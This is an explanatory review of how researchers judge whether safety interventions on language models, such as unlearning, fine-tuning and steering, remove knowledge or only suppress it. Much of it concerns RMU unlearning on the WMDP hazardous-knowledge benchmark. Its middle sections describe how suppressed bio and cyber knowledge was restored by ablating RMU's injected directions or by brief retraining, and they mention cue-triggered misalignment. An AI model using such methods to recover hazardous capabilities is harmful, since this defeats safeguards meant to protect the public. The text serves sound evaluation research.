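# Why a Safety Intervention Worked: Behavioural Rates and Internal Measurements as Evidence

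## Behavioural rates, internal measurements and mechanistic claims

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A safety intervention is a change developers make to such a model so that it misbehaves less often. Some interventions involve further training. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples, and machine unlearning is meant to make the model act as if it had never been trained on certain data. Other interventions, called steering, leave the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged and alter its internal state while it runs.

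Researchers usually test whether an intervention worked by giving the model the same prompts before and after, and comparing how often the bad behaviour appears. They often also explain the drop, saying for example that unlearning erased the knowledge, that the model never learned the trait, or that steering switched a concept off. Each of these is a mechanistic claim, a statement about which internal change produced the change in behaviour.

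An intervention can remove information or a disposition, so that it is no longer in the model in recoverable form, or suppress it, so that it remains but is not expressed under the conditions tested. The difference matters because a developer who suppresses a dangerous skill and then releases the model's weights may see the skill return once a user retrains the model a little.

### How researchers obtain a behavioural rate

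The behavioural firing rate is the share of test prompts, or of sampled responses, in which a given behaviour appears. The phrase does not refer to neurons. A behaviour "fires" when it shows up in the text that the model writes. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define the quantity formally, in slightly different symbols, as

r(M) = E[ 1{ M(x) ∈ Y(x) } ], with x drawn from D.

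Here D is a distribution of prompts, M(x) is the model's response to the prompt x, and Y(x) is the set of responses that count as the behaviour. The term 1{…} equals one when the response is in that set and zero otherwise, so its average is the rate of the behaviour.

In practice, researchers have to choose D and Y. Work on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, gives a typical example. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each because random sampling makes the answers vary. A second language model usually acts as judge. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the standard thresholds. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment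 with human values and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence condition keeps gibberish out of the count. A multiple-choice benchmark needs no judge, since a program can compare the answers with a key.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic that automates the whole procedure. One model invents scenarios, another plays the user, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. The rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. On 40 hand-labelled transcripts, the best judge's scores correlated well with the researchers' own (rank correlation 0.86). The choice of model to play the user affected the results more than is desirable. For one planted trait, the scores of a model with the trait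 and a model without it differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, and by about 6 points when the other models did.

A rate of 12% depends on the prompts, the judge and the cut-off as well as the model, and a small sample can miss a rare behaviour. Two models with the same rate can also differ greatly in how well they otherwise work. Wang and colleagues compare two models that other researchers had fine-tuned to show the same harmless quirk. Both showed it about 71% of the time, but in ordinary conversation one behaved normally and the other began repeating itself.

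### What researchers can measure inside a model

When a model processes the words "The Colosseum is in", every layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. An internal measurement is any quantity that researchers read from activations, weights or gradients (which training uses to adjust the weights) rather than from the output text.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, so the stream at any depth equals the encoded input plus everything that earlier components have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). For example, an early layer might add "famous landmark" to the vector for "Colosseum", and a later layer might add "Rome". A final step turns the last vector into a score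 for every possible next token. Researchers can also apply this step at an intermediate layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would have answered had it stopped there.

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept or trait. To get one for refusal, they might average the activations over prompts the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts it answers. They can then give a new activation a refusal score by measuring how far it points along that direction. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

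A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. If a probe trained on one layer classifies 92% of new reviews correctly, that layer contains information that correlates with the label and that a simple formula can pick up. But a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its answer.

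Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions without labelled examples. A second, smaller network learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary, and people then inspect the text on which each feature is active. One feature might be active on recipes and another on legal threats. This evidence is again correlational, because the label "recipes" only predicts when the feature is active. A different training run may also divide the same activations into different features.

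Researchers have to change a model's internals to measure their causal effects. Ablation sets a component, or the part of an activation that lies along a direction, to zero or to its average value. If the model then no longer completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the ablated part mattered for the answer. It may have mattered for a reason unrelated to the Colosseum's location, though, because the same activations also encode that the sentence is in English.

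Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the same landmark:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one layer with the saved ones.
3. Check how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for the other layers.

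The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift towards "Paris" identifies the parts that process the landmark rather than those that handle English or places in general. Patching can run in two directions, and the results can differ. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, replacing the activations of only one changes nothing, so a researcher who used only this second test, on one component at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither is involved.

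Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. For example, adding enough of a refusal direction may make a model decline harmless requests, such as explaining how to boil an egg. To check that the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general, researchers can also add a control vector, which should not change the target behaviour. A successful test shows that the steering vector can control the behaviour, but not whether the model relies on that vector without steering.

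Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort these methods by the kind of question they answer. Probes and sparse autoencoders establish association. Ablation, patching and steering establish the average effect of an intervention on the prompts tested. To infer what would have happened on a particular prompt under a change nobody made, researchers need further assumptions about what stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, often because of a verb such as "encodes" or the definite article in "the circuit". They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments.

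### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose fine-tuning cuts a misbehaviour from 20% of test prompts to 1%. The simplest claim is that the misbehaviour became rarer on those prompts. The two rates are enough to support this claim if the responses were judged fairly, and internal measurements would not strengthen it.

The much broader claim that the behaviour became rarer in all contexts needs evidence from more than the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code mixed with harmless chat. The models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. The researchers then added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With this instruction, the rate was 22.3% even when only 20% of the mix was insecure code. This pattern,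 in which a trait appears mainly when the prompt resembles the training context, is called conditionalisation. Further behavioural testing exposed it by using a kind of prompt that the standard questions had left out.

A paper may also claim that an internal quantity changed. This is easy to establish but often means little, because almost any training changes many internal quantities. How far activations move is also a poor guide to whether the information in them is gone. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested a rule that counts unlearning as specific to the forgotten facts if activations on those facts moved at least 1.5 times as far as activations on unrelated facts. An eraser that provably deletes all linear trace of the facts failed the rule at every layer of the small model GPT-2, while a model whose lower 27 layers still held the facts intact passed it.

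The mechanistic claim is that this quantity caused the change in behaviour, and testing it requires intervening on the quantity itself. Researchers can give the original model the new value, change nothing else, and see whether misbehaviour falls from 20% towards 1%. They can also put the old value back into the fine-tuned model and see whether misbehaviour returns. Even when both tests succeed, the result holds only for the prompts they used, and the same behaviour may also arise in other ways. Intervening can also reveal differences that observation misses. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) reports models that matched their safety-trained originals in refusals and on a probe, and differed from them only when the researchers perturbed their internal states.

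### Three models with the same rate

In a hypothetical case, a bank finds that its chatbot was accidentally trained on files listing clients' home towns and gives them out to anyone who asks. Three teams each repair a copy of the chatbot. An auditor then asks each copy 1,000 questions about clients, and each names the right town ten times, a rate of 1%.

Model A no longer contains the knowledge, because its team retrained it from scratch without the files. The clients are spread evenly across a hundred towns, so guessing yields ten correct answers in a thousand. Model B still contains the knowledge. Its team trained it not to give the answers, but its middle layers still compute the right town and a late layer blocks it. Model C behaves like the other two until a prompt opens with the header of the bank's internal files, and then it names the right town four times in ten.

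| Measurement | Model A: lost | Model B: hidden | Model C: needs a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right town, ordinary prompts | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Right town, prompts with the file header | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| Probe for the town, middle layers | 1% (chance) | far above chance | far above chance |
| After retraining on half the clients, right town for the other half | still near chance | rises quickly | rises quickly |

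A probe separates A from B, provided that the auditor trains it on some clients and tests it on others, so that it cannot memorise the list. Retraining also separates them, because retraining on half the towns restores the rest in B but not in A, which does not hold them. Neither method separates B from C, since both still hold the towns. The auditor has to test that pair with the header, and this test is purely behavioural. Once the header has worked, patching activations from a run with it into a run without it can show where in the model the cue takes effect. A and C differ on every row but the first, so an auditor who has never heard of the header can still tell them apart with the probe.

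B and C are hard to tell apart, because an apparent case of B may be a case of C whose cue nobody has found. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Internal measurements may narrow the search for a cue. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt tends to bring a trained trait back more strongly when the model's internal state more closely resembles its state in the training context.

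Kaleem built real counterparts of A and B using GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, both tiny by current standards. The facts were the birth cities of invented people, each assigned one of twelve cities. One version of each model was not trained on the facts about 48 of the people. Others were trained on all the facts and then put through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so that the facts would remain there. Kaleem compared the versions by AUROC, the chance that a random fact scores higher in one model than in the other, where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The models' answers gave an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55, so an audit of outputs would have passed the suppressed models. Probes gave 0.81 to 0.91, the logit lens 0.88 to 1.00, and the gain from retraining 0.65 to 0.80.

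One output measurement did distinguish the suppressed versions from the never-taught GPT-2, though it needs the model's probabilities as well as its words. The never-taught model gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0, or roughly one in eight thousand. In the suppressed versions the average was −28 or −46, both below one in a trillion. Lack of knowledge about a person would not explain such a low probability for that person's city in particular. Part of the drop was general damage, since probabilities also fell for people whom no model had learned about, but they fell further for the forgotten people.

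The internal measurements disagreed when Kaleem tested an ordinary unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely than they were before. Probes then put GPT-2 close to the never-taught version, at 0.52 to 0.61, but the retraining test still found a difference, at 0.61 and 0.69. Kaleem interprets this as knowledge that probes no longer find but retraining still recovers. The margin is small, and the retraining test used only one never-taught model, so nobody knows how much two such models would differ by chance. The result on the frozen models is firmer because the right answer was known in advance, but it covers only one way of hiding a fact.

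For larger models, a true Model A is usually unavailable because retraining from scratch without the data in question is too expensive. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) uses invented facts as a stand-in. The team asked ten models about Harry Potter and about fictitious authors whom no training text could have mentioned, then subtracted the internal state for an anonymised version of each question from the state for the original. The differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but scattered for the invented authors, and all nine of the team's measures separated the two sets. Some of the scatter could arise because a collection of unrelated authors is a less uniform subject than one famous series. The models also express their knowledge of Harry Potter freely, so the comparison covers present and absent knowledge but not suppressed knowledge.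 In models that had undergone unlearning, greater scatter correlated with less recovery of the knowledge through examples in the prompt (about −0.5), but the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of attack.

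## RMU unlearning and scrambled activations

Kaleem's models stored invented birth cities, but developers worry more about knowledge that could help someone spread a disease or attack a power grid. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test for such knowledge, which researchers still use. It also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that cuts scores on this test almost to the level of guessing. Li and colleagues described the result as removing hazardous knowledge, but within months an analysis of one RMU model's activations suggested that much of the knowledge was still there.

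### The benchmark and the loss

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A test that asked for weapon recipes would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it, and removed anything they judged sensitive. They kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters, scored similarly on the private and public questions before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the private ones.

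Each WMDP question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter it scores highest, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. WMDP accuracy is a behavioural rate that a developer wants to lower without reducing accuracy on general knowledge.

RMU is a form of fine-tuning, and it does not use the WMDP questions. It needs a "forget" set of hazardous text, for which Li and colleagues used biology papers and hacking material from the code-sharing site GitHub, and a "retain" set of ordinary text, for which they used Wikipedia articles. Training then lowers the sum of two losses:

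L_forget = average over tokens t of hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens t of ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here h(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the original model's activation at the same layer. The vector u is a random unit vector that Li and colleagues draw once and keep fixed throughout training. The number c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the second loss.

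The first loss pulls the activations for every word of a passage on anthrax towards the same long, meaningless vector, so the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the passage is about. The second loss penalises any change to the activations for an article on an unrelated subject, such as cathedrals. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues applied both losses at layer 7, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and updated weights only in layers 5 to 7.

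An earlier, more intuitive version of the method steered the model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject. Ablations showed that the benefit came from increasing the length of the activation vectors, not from the novice-like direction, so Li and colleagues replaced that direction with a random one and got the same performance.

### How Li and colleagues interpreted the drop in accuracy

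RMU worked much better than the three older methods it was compared with. After RMU, all three tested models' accuracy fell close to chance on hazardous questions and dropped only one or two points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
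| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The average loss was small, but losses were larger in subjects close to the unlearned material. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn, stayed at 45.8%.

Li and colleagues concluded that a model treated with RMU lacks the knowledge an attacker would want, so that even a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) would yield nothing useful. They recognised that a model might know an answer without giving it, so they ran two further tests.

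In one test, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. They inferred that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". The other test was an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. It broke the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the RMU version still produced gibberish. They tried this on only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) later found that hazardous text was also harder to extract from an RMU model than from the original when the model had to write freely, so the change in behaviour extends beyond multiple-choice questions.

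Li and colleagues concluded more from the probe result than it supports. Probes measure only activations, but the knowledge is stored in the weights, and RMU leaves the weights of most layers unchanged. If the later layers receive scrambled input, they may never retrieve the knowledge stored in their weights, and the probe will fail to detect it even though it is still there.

Li and colleagues similarly worried that, because they changed only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, after which its WMDP performance recovered. That experiment can't show whether RMU hid the knowledge or removed it either, because the model may have relearned it from the forget set.

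### Removing the injected vector

In the summer of 2024, two researchers compared the original Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations diverged sharply from the start of layer 8, and in the RMU model their norm (the length of the activation vector) jumped at the same point. The effect should appear there because the loss applies to the output of layer 7, which is the input to layer 8. RMU seemed to have trained the model to add a large junk vector to the residual stream whenever the topic was hazardous, and otherwise to work as before.

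The outputs were consistent with this. When the researchers asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original model named one, while the RMU model wrote "The" followed by a long run of blank lines.

The evidence so far was a correlation between strange activations and strange text, which fit both accounts of the missing knowledge. Removing the junk would help distinguish them. If RMU had erased the knowledge, the model should become fluent again but still do badly on WMDP. If the junk was only masking the knowledge, the model should also start answering correctly again.

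The researchers estimated the junk direction for each topic by averaging the difference between the two models' activations, then ablated both directions in the RMU model. Its text became mostly coherent, and its activations moved back towards the original model's. Its WMDP accuracy also rose, closing about 71% of the gap to the original model in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the accuracies Li and colleagues reported, the model would answer roughly 54% of the biology questions and 35% of the cybersecurity questions correctly.

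Deleting two directions doesn't add any knowledge of virology to a model. Some of the regained points may reflect general reasoning, because a model that is coherent again can rule out implausible answers. But a recovery of more than 20 points in biology is hard to explain unless much of the knowledge was still in the model, suppressed rather than removed.

The researchers proposed that RMU's effect has two parts. The shallow part comes from the junk, and ablation undoes it. The deeper part remains after the junk is gone, and the model can then be fluent but wrong. For example, when asked the influenza question again, the ablated model replied that no such mutation was known.

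It is tempting to treat the remaining 29% in biology and 55% in cybersecurity as the share of knowledge that RMU really erased. The experiment doesn't support this. The remainder shows only that this ablation failed to restore those answers, and there are several possible reasons:

- RMU may have erased some of the knowledge.
- The knowledge may survive in a form that the model can't reach, and some other intervention might bring it back.
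- The estimated directions may miss part of the junk, particularly if it varies from prompt to prompt.
- The ablation may do some damage of its own. The researchers did not report what happens when they delete the same directions from the original model, which would have measured this.

The cybersecurity figure is also sensitive to small errors. The original gap was only about 16 points, so a one-point error in accuracy changes the recovered share by about six percentage points.

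The researchers offered a hypothesis about the deeper part. In a transformer, many neurons work like a rule with a condition and an action. The input weights determine when the neuron is active, and the output weights determine what it then writes to the residual stream. RMU's code changes only the output weights, so a neuron that used to be active on virology and write something useful would still be active on virology, but would now write junk. Ablation deletes the junk but doesn't restore what the neuron used to write. If this is right, RMU overwrote a little of what the model had stored and masked a larger amount.

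The hypothesis fits the way the code works, but the recovery figures would look the same under the other explanations, so they don't support it over the others. The researchers' preliminary experiments to test it more directly were inconclusive. A decisive experiment would have to show that the neurons RMU redirected are the ones that used to supply the missing answers. Restoring all the old output weights would not show this, because it would recreate the original model.

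This was informal work on a single pair of models, so the 71% and 45% figures may not hold for RMU in general. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, because a good part of this model's hazardous knowledge came back without any new training, which is enough to refute the claim that RMU had erased it.

### Why scrambling works, and where it fails

Later work explains more of the gibberish. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues assumed that RMU moves every hazardous token's activation to the target vector plus a little noise. They calculated that, after the later layers process these activations, the scores for the next token would vary almost at random around fixed values, whatever the prompt. To check this, they recorded the highest score at each step as the model answered WMDP questions.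 These top scores were generally lower in the RMU model, as expected if no token stood out as the right continuation.

The same assumption could also explain why the jailbreak failed. The attack estimates how much each possible change to the prompt would raise the probability of the target answer. If the activation at layer 7 is nearly the same whatever the prompt, every change seems to have almost no effect, and the search can't identify which ones help. That would happen whether or not the later layers still hold the knowledge, so the gibberish after 2,500 steps is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

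Huu-Tien and colleagues also found that RMU, with c fixed at 6.5, unlearned well when applied at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B but badly from layer 11 onwards. Activation norms grow with depth, and in the later layers they already exceeded 6.5 before training. These norms barely changed during training, and the forget loss did not converge.

Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the original activation's own length:

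L_forget = average over hazardous samples x of ‖h(x) − β·‖h₀(x)‖·u‖²

With β = 5, the target is always five times as long as the activation it replaces. At layer 7, Adaptive RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 23.7% in biology and 26.5% in cybersecurity, compared with 28.8% on both for ordinary RMU in the same experiments. MMLU accuracy also fell slightly further, to 55.0% rather than 56.8%. The benefit was larger in the middle and late layers, where Adaptive RMU lowered average biology accuracy by 15.6 points more than ordinary RMU did. This supports the idea that the size of the injected vector matters, but scrambling the activations more thoroughly does not bring the method closer to erasing the knowledge.

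Any random direction apparently works, provided that it stays the same throughout training. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, trained Zephyr-7B with one fixed random vector, and its average WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new random vector at every step, accuracy stayed at 53.1%, because the successive updates cancelled out and the activations hardly changed.

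These experiments used a variant of RMU whose training target is the original activation plus a large vector, rather than the large vector alone. A model that meets this target exactly still carries the original activation, shifted by a constant. Accuracy still falls almost to guessing, so a low WMDP score implies little about what the activations contain.

Huu-Tien and colleagues then replaced the random vector with meaningful ones. Llama-3-8B trained with a direction associated with refusal had a WMDP accuracy of 31.8%, close to the 34.0% it reached with a random vector. But the model trained with the refusal direction refused every harmless instruction in their test, compared with 4.8% for the random-vector model. An evaluator who looked only at WMDP and MMLU would have thought the two models similar. The researchers accept that their variants may be "superficial masking" rather than true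 erasure, and they say that how unlearning works in language models is controversial.

Steering with a meaningful vector, without any training, did not reproduce the effect. As the researchers increased the vector's strength, WMDP and MMLU accuracy either stayed the same or fell together. Training seems to make the effect selective by teaching the model to recognise hazardous text and inject the vector only there.

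### RMU in 2026

RMU remains one of the most widely used unlearning methods, and researchers still compare new methods against it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports lower WMDP scores than RMU's on Zephyr-7B, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy. Researchers have also found other uses for RMU. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) applies it to make models uncertain about questions they can answer.

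RMU's lack of precision is now well documented. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, taught a small model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them and nothing else. RMU reduced accuracy on those occupations to near chance, but accuracy on the same people's university subjects also fell, from 99% to 19%. Tuning the layer and other settings did not solve the problem. This is to be expected, because RMU moves all the activations for a topic to a single point, so later layers can't distinguish a question about someone's job from one about their degree. This may also be why Zephyr-7B lost its knowledge of introductory virology.

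Shkabrii and colleagues propose a method with a weaker requirement, PINT, which lets activations on the forget set differ as long as they carry no information about the next token. They prove that whenever RMU's forget loss is small, PINT's is too, so collapsing all the activations to one point is an extreme way of meeting PINT's requirement. PINT kept accuracy on the university subjects at 97%. In a separate test on invented authors, probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from RMU or any of the other five methods. But PINT is trained to remove the kind of information these probes detect, so the result leaves open whether the weights still hold the facts.

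RMU is also easy to reverse. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which later training, even on unrelated data, restores knowledge that methods of this type had apparently removed. Unrelated data can't teach the missing facts, so this evidence avoids the ambiguity in Li and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiment. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness to the loss. It argues that RMU changes activations largely along the directions in which they already vary most, and that further training can easily undo such changes. It proposes confining the changes to directions in which activations vary little.

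## Whether fine-tuning removes knowledge or suppresses it

RMU scrambles activations by design, so knowledge can easily survive in the layers it doesn't change. Most other unlearning methods instead train the model to change its answers. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. Others train on random labels or teach the model to prefer a different answer. If accuracy on the forget set then falls to almost zero while accuracy on other data stays about the same, researchers often conclude that the model no longer has the knowledge.

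This conclusion assumes that a model with the knowledge would use it. To answer a question about Harry Potter, a model must have the fact stored in its weights, retrieve it, and put it into words. A failure at any step lowers accuracy, so a low score doesn't show which step failed.

### Forgetting with only the last layer changed

The final step is easy to isolate in an image classifier. The classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer then compares the features with one weight vector for each class, such as "aeroplane" or "ship", and outputs the class that matches best.

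In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used published unlearning methods to make classifiers forget whole classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the original model recognised 94% of the pictures in the class to be forgotten. Training with random labels cut this to zero. The researchers then froze the features and trained a new last layer on all ten classes. This probe recognised 92.5% of the supposedly forgotten pictures.

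They also ran the unlearning methods with every layer frozen except the last. Accuracy on the forgotten classes still fell to zero or a few per cent in nearly every test, and accuracy on the other classes was about as good as when the whole network could change. The exception was a method based on linear algebra, which left accuracy on the forgotten classes above 50% when there were several classes to forget, whether or not the other layers were frozen. The frozen models compute exactly the same features as the original, so their forgetting must be suppression. Accuracy on the forgotten classes can therefore fall to zero without any change to what the network extracts from a picture.

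Gao and colleagues also explain how the last layer does this. In a well-trained classifier, the weight vector for a class points the same way as the average feature vector of that class. After unlearning, this alignment survived for the retained classes and broke for the forgotten one. They prove a version of the result for gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retained classes. The proof assumes that all pictures of a class have the same features, that the classes are evenly spread out, and that the features do not move during unlearning. The weight vector for the forgotten class k then becomes

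w_k = −(1 − γ)·μ_k, with 0 < γ < 1,

where μ_k is the average feature vector of that class. The vector for "aeroplane" now points directly away from the aeroplanes, so the model prefers any other label for them.

### Stored knowledge and its retrieval in language models

A language model has no separate weight vector for Harry Potter, so finding the step that unlearning breaks takes more work. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt. They relied on a common account of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each transformer layer that seems to store most factual knowledge. On this account, its output is a weighted sum:

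MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each term comes from one neuron. The coefficient m is how active the neuron is on the current input, and the value vector v is what its output weights add to the residual stream, such as a vector that makes "Hogwarts" and "wand" more likely.

Unlearning could change the value vectors, the coefficients, or attention, which carries information from one word to another. Hong and colleagues used two fine-tuning methods to make LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B-Instruct forget ten well-known concepts each. They then restored one kind of component at a time, usually across five neighbouring layers, and calculated

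recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring).

Hong and colleagues measured recovery using the mean squared difference between the model's next-token scores and the original model's. A recovery of 1 means that the original output is back. Restoring the value vectors gave a recovery below 0.001 in every layer they tried. Restoring attention outputs in the middle or late layers gave at least 0.3, and restoring the MLP coefficients in only the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Restoring the coefficients and attention outputs together gave more than 0.9. They concluded that fine-tuning had left the stored knowledge alone and changed how the model retrieves it.

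The result for the value vectors is limited evidence that they survived unlearning, because restoring a vector makes no difference if its coefficient keeps it switched off, even if unlearning had damaged it. The coefficient result is better evidence, because the unlearned model's own value vectors produced nearly the original output with the original coefficients.

But those coefficients came from the original model as it answered the same question. By the last few layers, that model has probably computed the answer, and its coefficients largely determine which words come next. Patching them into the unlearned model may supply the answer rather than uncover it. A copy of LLaMA2 never trained on text about Harry Potter might also score well after such a patch, but no such copy exists to test. The score also counts any return to the original output, including its style, not just correct facts.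 The experiment is good evidence that late coefficients account for much of the change in behaviour, but weaker evidence that the unlearned model could still compute the answer on its own.

### Relearning and reversible forgetting

Researchers can also test this through relearning, which doesn't require activations from the original model. They fine-tune the unlearned model briefly and check whether the lost performance returns. As with RMU, recovery after training on unrelated text is good evidence that the facts were still in the model, but recovery after training on the forget set may be new learning. To rule that out, researchers need to know how quickly a model that never had the facts would learn them.

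Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief relearning almost restores the original accuracy on the forget set, and irreversible if a large drop remains. They call it catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set collapses as well. The goal of unlearning is irreversible forgetting that is not catastrophic. The relearning data can be the forget set, retained data from the same domain or unrelated text, but it can't be larger than the forget set.

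One series of experiments used gradient ascent to process 100 successive requests to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. The model was then trained again on the whole forget set, a step called relearning. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Each cell below gives the value after unlearning, followed by the value after relearning.

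| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Mean PCA distance, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

After unlearning, accuracies of 9.1% and 0.0% both look like complete forgetting, but only the first model recovered.

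Some of that recovery may be new learning, since the relearning data included the text on which the model was then tested. With another unlearning method, forget-set accuracy ended at 83.8%, well above where it started. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's representations, but practice on the test material is a simpler explanation. The retain set provides better evidence of suppression. Retain-set accuracy rose from 6.2% to 65.0% after a short period of training on the forget set, which could hardly have taught a ruined model everything it needs for other text.

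Xu and colleagues then looked for internal measurements that distinguish the two kinds of collapse. They recorded each layer's activations on the same inputs before unlearning, after unlearning, and after relearning, and compared them in three main ways.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the leading direction of a layer's activations in the original model and in the changed model. PCA shift measures how far the layer's average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's top two directions. The mean PCA distance in the table averages the size of this shift over layers.

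Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models relate the same inputs to one another. If X and Y hold the two models' activations, centred on their average and with one row for each input, then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖·‖YYᵀ‖).

The matrix XXᵀ contains the similarity between the first model's activations for each pair of inputs, and YYᵀ contains the same for the second model. CKA is 1 when the two matrices have the same pattern, even if one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, and near 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

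Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. For weight θᵢ, it is the average of (∂ log p / ∂θᵢ)², where p is the probability the model gives to the text. A value near zero means that small changes to the weight hardly affect the predictions.

When forgetting was reversible, CKA stayed high or recovered, and the PCA and Fisher measurements largely returned to their original values after relearning. When it was irreversible, the leading directions changed across many layers, CKA stayed low, and the Fisher values moved towards zero and stayed there. Even before relearning, the mean PCA distance was about 10 in the two models that recovered and 133 in the one that did not, so it distinguished the two cases in advance, which a forget-set score can't do.

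These measurements distinguish suppression from general destruction, which is easier than distinguishing it from clean erasure. In the model that did not recover, the mean PCA distance was 121 on the retain set, almost as large as on the forget set, and the model could no longer do either task. The prediction is also based on only three learning rates, though Xu and colleagues repeated each with four random seeds.

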